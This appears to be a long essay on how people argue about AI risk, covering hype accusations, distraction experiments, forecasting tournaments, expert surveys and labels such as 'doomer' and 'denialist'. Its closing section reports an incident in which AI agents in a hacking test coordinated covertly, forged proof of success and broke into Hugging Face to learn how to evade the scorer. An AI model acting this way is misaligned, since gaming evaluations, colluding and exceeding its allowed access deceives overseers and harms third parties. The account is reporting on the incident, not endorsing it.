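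A 2026 piece from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in effect puts every company in the last row. It says readers should see the companies' talk of danger only as a way to "manufacture public trust". If that is right, people should ignore what the companies say and look for other evidence, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

Motives matter much less when a speaker offers an argument or data that other people can check, but they still give a reason to ask what the speaker left out. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) raises this question about OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document in which the company describes the model's training and failures. The card includes a much-repeated story in which the model gets a human worker to solve an online test designed to keep machines out. The article points out that the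 card omits the human testers' prompts and interventions, which is a good criticism whatever OpenAI's motives were. The article also suggests that companies publish such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy", but this is a guess, which the article qualifies with "perhaps".

### Company leaders, and people who resigned

Company leaders have an interest in making AI sound powerful. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites worldwide AI investment of $252.3 billion in 2024. According to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, the leaders reply that they are warning people about an inevitable future and that safety is a top priority. Their conduct offers some clues about whether this is true.

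Many of the people selling AI have dismissed fears about it. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried". If talk of extinction helped sell AI, most sellers should have joined in. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, with ChatGPT on the market, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. This shift is hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings advertise the product. It fits the theory that Altman used fear to attract money and staff and dropped it once he had them, but it also fits a sincere change of mind.

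If critics treat both reassurance and alarm as proof of a commercial motive, nothing a company says could count against the motive theory. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts tobacco companies, which spread doubt about a danger, with AI companies, which he says flood the public with future risks. In 2018, Seth Baum had raised the opposite possibility, that AI companies might copy the tobacco companies and play the danger down.

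In a June 2026 statement quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the development of the most advanced AI. A pause would be expensive for Anthropic, but the company gives up very little by endorsing the option. A company that accepted binding limits on its own work, whatever its rivals did, would give much better evidence that it meant what it said.

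Some people have made sacrifices to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to talk freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. The advertising theory can't explain either case. But giving up money shows that a person is sincere, and sincere people are often wrong. Those who resign in protest are also likely to be the most worried members of a large staff, so their departures are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. They mostly contribute their arguments and their knowledge of what happens inside the companies.

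Critics sometimes extend the charge to people outside the industry. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, calls Eliezer Yudkowsky an "AI doom-monger" and stresses that the technology billionaire Peter Thiel once funded his institute. But Scherer also reports that Yudkowsky supports a moratorium on building data centres, which is hard to reconcile with promoting the AI industry. Yudkowsky has a book to sell, but so do Bender and Hanna, and that doesn't make either book wrong.

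### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

The distraction claim is separate from the question of motive, because a sincere warning could still draw attention from other problems. The worry is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, quotes a scholar who said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, which doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its call for discussion of "actual risks" in place of existential ones, a contrast that presupposes that existential risks are not actual.

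Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone.

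Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. Because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, they corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
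| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce concern about anything else. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger Study 3. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distracting effect is still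 possible but a large one is unlikely.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes draws the suitably modest conclusion that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments could not test whether talk of existential risk distracts institutions, which is the version of the claim that matters most for policy. A survey respondent can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a research funder has a fixed budget. Noema warned in 2023 that regulators and researchers, as well as the public, might be distracted, and *AI and the falling sky*, a journal article, argues that existential risk makes headlines at the expense of immediate threats.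 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open its effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies and invited people to sign a petition, but their article judges the distraction claim only on the ratings.

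Researchers who study policy attention first have to decide what counts as distraction. Suppose a legislature used to spend 10 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms, and now spends 40, divided equally between present harms and extinction. The share for present harms has fallen from 100 to 50 percent, but the time has doubled to 20 hours. Whether the extinction warnings helped or hurt depends on what the legislature would have done without them, and ChatGPT's release would have increased interest in AI anyway. Politicians may also resist being distracted. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues.

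### Is "artificial intelligence" a misleading name?

Bender takes the charge of hype further than most critics by applying it to the name of the whole field. In her 2026 article she argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. They needed a label that would cover their varied problems, appeal to a funder and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's rival work on "cybernetics". Today the term covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces, recommend products and generate text.

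Bender thinks this helps salespeople in two ways. It suggests that a single flexible thing performs all these tasks, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes. It also lets the most impressive product lend credibility to the others. Chatbots write fluently, and people instinctively imagine a mind behind fluent language, as users of the simple chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. A company selling software that screens job applicants can benefit from that impression by calling its product "AI" too. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes an interview in which Bender said that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money".

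In effect, Bender is saying that a question such as "Is artificial intelligence dangerous?" presupposes that such a thing exists. Her practical advice is sound, because "AI in hospitals" could refer to a program that transcribes dictation or to one that chooses treatments, and the two need different rules.

Bender's broader argument has weaknesses. McCarthy's wish for funding explains why he chose the name, but it doesn't show that the name is inaccurate, just as an executive's interest doesn't show that a warning is false. Broad terms can also be useful, as "medicine" is even though it covers both aspirin and surgery. The claim that these are all separate systems was much stronger a few years ago. A single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions about photographs, which is the kind of generality that she says the name falsely suggests. This doesn't prove that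 the model thinks, but it means that the shared name sometimes refers to a single system.

In 2025 the journalist Max Read made a narrower complaint, that people use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean anything from a useful new chatbot to the end of the world. He noted that one of the few verifiable definitions was in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. It is hard to judge whether a forecast that "AGI is coming soon" is hype until the forecaster says which meaning is intended.

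### Why exposing hype may not be enough

Some critics on the left think their allies rely too much on the word "hype". In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define AI hype as a "lie of exaggeration", a promise that a tool can do something it can't. They agree that there is plenty of it, but they argue that calling something hype is a technical criticism and that many of the worst uses of AI don't depend on the technology working well.

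One of their examples is the American government's use of AI to search for foreign students whose social media posts might justify cancelling their visas. The software will make mistakes, but these may help if the aim is to frighten people into silence, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Their other main example is wages. An employer can hold down pay by threatening to replace workers with a machine, even if the machine does worse work. Workers who prove that the machine is overrated may still lose their jobs to it, just as cheap furniture took much of the market from better furniture.

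Blix and Glimmer are right that a system can be both overrated and harmful, and that showing it is overrated doesn't remedy the harm. They are less careful about motives, inferring from officials' refusal to correct two wrongful immigration cases that the mistakes were "part of the agenda all along". Refusing to correct a mistake shows that officials were willing to keep its results, but not that they planned it. Blix and Glimmer say they want words for fighting with, and the substitutes they suggest for "hype", such as "automated union busting", are loaded labels too.

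Scherer, who also worries about workers, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the threat of replacement frightens people because they believe the hype, and that politicians who accept the premise of an AI revolution end up debating on the industry's terms. His case depends on AI being much less useful than its makers say. His evidence includes a 2025 study in which AI tools made programmers 19 percent less productive. Such results go out of date quickly because they describe one year's tools. Blix and Glimmer's argument is more durable because most of it would still hold if AI turned out to work.

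### What happened to "AI Snake Oil"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used "AI snake oil", one of the harshest labels in the debate, as the name of their newsletter and, in 2024, of their first book. Snake oil was a fake medicine, so the phrase suggests a swindler. Narayanan defined it more narrowly to Princeton Engineering, as AI that doesn't work as advertised and probably can't. That definition doesn't depend on intent, and it covers only some products. Kapoor told Tech Policy Press that "despite the title" both of them were fairly optimistic about certain uses of AI, especially in knowledge work.

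In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their "AI Snake Oil" newsletter after their essay "AI as Normal Technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that the essay's success had persuaded them to write more about AI's medium-term future, whereas "AI Snake Oil" was about its present and near-term effects. They express no regret about the old name. *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, still describes the earlier project as "calling out dubious and harmful AI applications", and the book has kept its title.

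The milder name has also caused misunderstandings. Some readers took "normal" to mean trivial or predictable, although the essay compares AI to electricity and expects it to have profound effects. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been better in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to signal their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. They also had to tell readers not to mistake them for AI sceptics because of the new title.

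## Studies of what AI experts disagree about, from 2022

Narayanan and Kapoor gave their newsletter a milder name, but they still disagree with people who expect superintelligence soon. If hostile language causes the disagreement about AI risk, rather than just accompanying it, long and polite discussion should bring people's views closer together, and not only teach them to describe each other's views fairly.

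Experts' estimates of AI risk differ widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives Yampolskiy's P(doom) as 99 percent and that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, as less than 1 percent, with many estimates in between. Field also cites a survey of thousands of authors from a leading AI conference, in which roughly 40 percent of respondents saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

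*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and the chance of human extinction at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record on short-range predictions, put them at 2.13 and 0.38 percent. Participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

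The two groups disagreed less about near-term technology. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates were too late, though the experts' was closer. AFP (July 2026), in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest", reported perfect scores for systems from two Chinese companies.

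The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the gap in the tournament arose because many participants had perhaps never encountered the case for extinction risk before, and a couple of months of discussion, with a dozen other questions to answer, was too little time to absorb it.

### Eight weeks of moderated discussion

The institute tested this explanation with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 and released the results in March 2024. (Josh Rosenberg, the first author, is not the Louis Rosenberg who wrote "The rise of AI denialism".) The team recruited 22 people, 11 on each side. One group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The other consisted of AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew AI well, and the team expected them to give more than 10 percent. Open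 Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of this second group.

Rosenberg and colleagues called the groups "AI skeptics" and "AI concerned". These names are much milder than "denialists" and "doomers", but not perfectly neutral, since "concerned" implies that the other group is unconcerned. One sceptic put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because the description fitted sceptics too, and another wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

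The sceptics first read a series of essays making the case that AI could transform or destroy civilisation. Participants then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with a member of the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in a few times when the forum discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

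All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that leaves either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Concerned" | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| "Skeptics" | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

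The discussion did little to produce even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited policy responses to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take the danger more seriously. Four sceptics lowered their estimates and five raised theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

These results fit poorly with Alexander's explanation. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants said the same of the sceptics. A few people on both sides still thought their opponents misunderstood them, and there may be a deeper kind of understanding that eight weeks can't produce.

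### Questions that would change their minds

The team also asked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as informative, because an answer that everyone expects won't change anyone's mind. Participants and moderators suggested about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising.

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median pair on this question consisted of a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael put it at 22.9, which made a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the testers found these abilities,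 Blake would rise only to 0.22 percent and Yael would rise to 30.5, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If they found nothing, Yael would fall to 19.4 and the gap would narrow to 19.2. Combining the two people's forecasts gives about a 22 percent chance that the testers find the abilities, so the gap they should expect in 2030 is:

(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) ≈ 21.7 points

Answering the best available question would therefore narrow the disagreement by about one point out of 22.7, and by about 5 percent on the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues preferred. It would narrow mainly because Yael would become less worried if nothing alarming turned up.

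The table shows the median answers to this question and four others. Each group's medians can come from different people, so the columns don't combine exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, "concerned" | Chance, "skeptics" | Catastrophe estimate if it happens, "concerned" | Catastrophe estimate if it happens, "skeptics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
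| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The last row can now be compared with a reported event. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluids. The sceptics had thought success in mathematics more likely than the concerned group had, and neither group expected it to change their view of the danger much. Faster American economic growth or compulsory testing of AI systems, also popular topics, would not have changed the median person's view on either side.

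Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. If prominent alignment researchers became far less worried, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk wouldn't change, while the concerned group's would drop from 25 percent to 6 percent. Labels could deepen this distrust of the other side, but it can also arise without them.

### Why the gap remained

The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. Calling the sceptics "AI denialists" would therefore misdescribe their view of AI's long-run capability.

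The sceptics expected the consequences to come much later, however. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. The concerned group thought most of this danger would come before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone.

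Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to differences in outlook that go beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They thought many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group thought humanity would survive only if many things went right, because more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would live safely alongside machines smarter than themselves.

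This describes the gap well, but it doesn't explain why some people trust one kind of reasoning and some the other. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know, but suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may play a part. They also point out that there's no evidence anyone can forecast technology so far ahead. The team later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

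### What this says about labels

The participants had time, moderators and mild labels for each other, but their median estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100 at the end. Loaded labels therefore can't be the only cause of the disagreement.

This doesn't show that labels do no harm, because Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group arguing as "doomers" against "denialists". With those labels, the estimates might have moved further apart, or many participants might have quit. The team also chose participants partly for being good to work with, and they may behave differently from most people who argue about AI risk on social media.

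The sceptics had already given their low estimates in 2022, before "doomer" became the usual word. It therefore seems weak to explain their views by blaming labels and arguing that eight weeks is too short to undo years of insults. Settling whether labels are to blame would require running the same collaboration with far more than 22 participants, assigned at random to mild or loaded names.

People in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't reliably converge either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied scholars who had joined such projects. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

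### "Tool" and "agent"

Field surveyed a broader group of experts and explained part of the disagreement differently. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

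The experts' answers formed two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field complains that the online debate has turned tribal, with name-calling such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Field's own cluster names are an improvement because they describe beliefs about machines, but "uncontrollable" is too strong, because a person can expect AI to try to preserve itself and still think engineers will manage to control it.

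The clusters are also less distinct than the use of two names suggests. In the survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements, and it would be hard to place them in either cluster.

Many of Field's respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. (The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Respondents who knew the terms worried more. Of those familiar with "scalable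 oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which would produce the same correlation. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration could explain instrumental convergence after dozens of hours of study, but still put the risk at about a tenth of a percent.

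Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, ranging from an essay by Stuart Russell to a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. This result doesn't support the unfamiliarity theory, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether better knowledge would change minds.

### One argument taken apart

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in public statements. They had several language models break each guest's argument about AI into premises, across 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

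The models sorted the premises into five types. The examples below come from the arguments of LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes.

| Type of premise | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual: what is true now | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (implied) |
| Forecast: what will be true | People will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves |
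| Causal: what leads to what | The assistants will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail | A system that modifies itself can hide code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it will last |
| Definitional: what something counts as | – | Controlling superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual motion machine for safety |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | Human extinction would be unacceptable (shared) | Human extinction would be unacceptable (shared) |

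On this analysis, the two men share the value that matters most. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that leaves no survivors.

The sorting is not always convincing. Yampolskiy's premise that an existential risk offers no second chance counts as factual, but it is close to true by definition, and LeCun could accept it while denying that any likely failure would be existential. Someone could also accept both LeCun's conclusion that the risks are manageable and Yampolskiy's that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, if they thought the remaining risk was small enough to accept. How much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, so the two may disagree about values more than the analysis suggests.

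Koçak and colleagues compared every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. Causal claims made up 40 percent of the basic points of disagreement, forecasts 26 percent, current facts 19 percent and values 11 percent. In the debate about AI companions, values made up about a third, and the two sides often disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, so their claims didn't contradict each other. That debate was much smaller, however, and the larger share for values could be due to chance.

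Koçak and colleagues say that the adversarial collaboration also found a conflict over causes and forecasts rather than morals. That is broadly right, but it leaves out the disagreement about which kinds of evidence to trust, which doesn't fit any of the five types. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give an interviewer may differ from their private ones.

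An earlier abstract of *Why They Disagree* contrasted the "doomer" and "boomer" perspectives. The September 2026 abstract uses neither word, and the analysis refers to optimists and pessimists, though "doomer" and "boomer" still appear in the introduction. The new terms are better because the models classified conclusions rather than people, and one speaker can be an optimist about jobs and a pessimist about extinction.

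Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both critics and supporters of the existential risk case switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether the terms mean the same thing. Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt three common objections to that case as numbered premises, and deliberately didn't attribute the full argument to any particular critic. A reader can then reject one premise without having to decide what sort of person holds it.

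### A joint statement by two rival teams

In the best-known example of opponents writing together, two rival teams produced a joint statement about AI. "AI 2027", published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor's rival essay, "AI as Normal Technology", appeared the same month. In July 2025, some members of the two teams met at a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist from neither team, then drafted a statement that both teams revised until they could sign it.

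Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement. Among them are that:

- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably follow human values, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
- AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors check them.
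- A secret, rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

They also agreed that the world would not be normal at all if the next decade brought "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper. The three from the "AI 2027" team think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive in that time, and gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that such systems would need long experience in the real world, which would slow everything down. The teams also disagree about whether other safeguards could control a very powerful AI if its values were wrong.

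The statement refers to its authors by first name or by the title of what they wrote, and calls nobody a doomer or a denialist. The contrast is a little sharper outside the statement. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the "AI 2027" team write that the public sees them as the "AI will be fast" people and their rivals as the "AI will be slow" people, and they call this "pretty close" to the truth. These are still labels, but they state the disputed claim without judging it.

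The two teams were polite to each other, but their underlying disagreement remained. The "AI 2027" team call it "paradigmatic", and Narayanan and Kapoor devote part of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a "middle ground" is hard to find. Because both teams expect much the same until about 2029, the next few years may not show which of them is right. Their shared forecasts can also be wrong. The signatories all expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but the Navier–Stokes result is already evidence against that, at least if mathematics counts as science.

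Two projects from 2026 also sought common ground between the camps, though neither measured disagreement between them. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, from the American think tank RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want the polarised sides to work on two problems that they think everyone faces: how people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and how rival powers can stay at peace while they work that out. In July, economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. People can agree with that warning whether their P(doom) is 0.1 percent or 50 percent.

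## "AI denialism" and the arguments of 2025 and 2026

Journalists and columnists have chosen their words less carefully than the two teams that signed the joint statement. In 2025 Louis Rosenberg and others used "AI denialism" for doubts about what AI can do. In September 2026 *The Nation* used "AI risk deniers" for people who doubt that AI is dangerous, which is a different charge and needs different evidence.

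### Doubt as a stage of grief

Rosenberg's essay "The rise of AI denialism" was circulating by 2 December 2025. Its main explanation for the denialism is that society is "collectively entering the first stage of grief" because people fear that machines will soon out-think them (quoted in C C, 2025, *The rise of AI denialism*, a forum post). In a companion essay for VentureBeat, Rosenberg says that opinion turned in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many casual users. Commentators then declared that progress was slowing, that AI was a financial bubble and that its output was "slop". He calls the talk of a bubble a "societal defense mechanism".

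His best evidence is that AI had become far more capable than most computer scientists had predicted five years earlier. His business figures are weaker. In one survey he cites, 20 percent of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI, which suggests that most had yet to see much value. In another, 85 percent had increased their AI investment that year, but investment also rises during a bubble.

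Grief would explain why people doubt AI's abilities only if the doubts were mistaken, and the explanation can't establish that they are. A critic could easily reverse the argument and say that people who expect superintelligence are looking for a saviour, and we would learn just as little about AI's abilities from that.

Rosenberg has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade, and he fears that AI systems will learn to read people's emotions and manipulate them. He attacks denial because he thinks it leaves people unprepared for these dangers. On risk, he is closer to the people called doomers than to the companies accused of hype.

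Richard Stevens, a lawyer and a fellow of the Discovery Institute, answered Rosenberg in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published in Mind Matters. Stevens points out that Rosenberg's essay names no denialists and attributes phrases like "AI slop" to unnamed pundits, so readers can't check what anyone argued. He also notices that Rosenberg switches between denialism, which is the rejection of established facts, and denial in the psychology of grief, which is a way of coping with something painful. Rosenberg thereby treats disagreement as a symptom. Stevens calls this "poisoning the well" because it prejudices readers against the critics before they have heard the criticism.

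These are good objections, but Stevens overstates the insult. He claims in his subtitle that the accusation smears critics as "mentally disordered". Grief is not a disorder, and Rosenberg calls denial a reasonable reaction and says he shares some of the unease. Stevens also defines real AI denialism so narrowly that almost nobody could be guilty of it. His examples are "AI doesn't exist", "LLMs are fake; nobody uses them" and "AI systems never improve". Someone who insisted in late 2026 that progress had ended with GPT-5 would not count as a denialist, no matter how much evidence they ignored.

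### Mounk's three forms of denialism

The political scientist Yascha Mounk had already given the term a more definite meaning in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*. The essay probably dates from about spring 2025, because it discusses a *New Yorker* article by Jia Tolentino as recent. Mounk describes three kinds of article that he found in respected newspapers and magazines, and he concedes something to each.

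| What the articles say | Mounk's reply | What Mounk concedes |
|---|---|---|
| AI is incompetent | In most fields it rivals all but the most gifted people | Chatbots make up quotations when they can't find the real one |
| AI is a "stochastic parrot" that only repeats likely sequences of words | Human thought may depend on matching patterns too, and the machine does the work either way | Chatbots do work by predicting the next word |
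| AI will have little effect on the economy | The internet transformed the economy despite the dot-com crash, and firms need time to reorganise | Neither mass disruption of office work nor the promised gains in productivity have appeared |

The last concession most undermines his choice of label. He accepts that the economists in the third group are right about the present, and he disagrees with them about the future. He also says that it "remains at best an open question" whether new jobs will replace lost ones, as they did after earlier inventions, which means that disagreeing with him about it is not denial.

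"Stochastic parrot" is a claim about how a system works, so a person can believe it without underrating what the system does. One of Mounk's readers, a programmer involved in AI, agreed that the term describes current models and still called his essay a good survey. Another told him he was right to dismiss "the ostriches" but wrong to accept the hype, and warned of "hype grifters".

Tolentino is an odd example of someone who denies what AI can do. She admitted she had never used ChatGPT, and Mounk fairly compares her to a priest who denounces the railways without having ridden a train. But the complaints he quotes are mainly about harm. She says that chatbots disguise bias and that heavy users become lonelier and more dependent. The complaint about dependence suggests that chatbots do something for their users, since people seldom become dependent on a product that doesn't.

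### The Hugging Face break-in

The charge of denying risk became more common after July 2026, when a large number of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

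OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the test's makers had not noticed that the flaw couldn't be used in that way. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software. In five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

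Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the proof for any task. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never put this check in place. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and broke into its computers, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked so they could get around the check.

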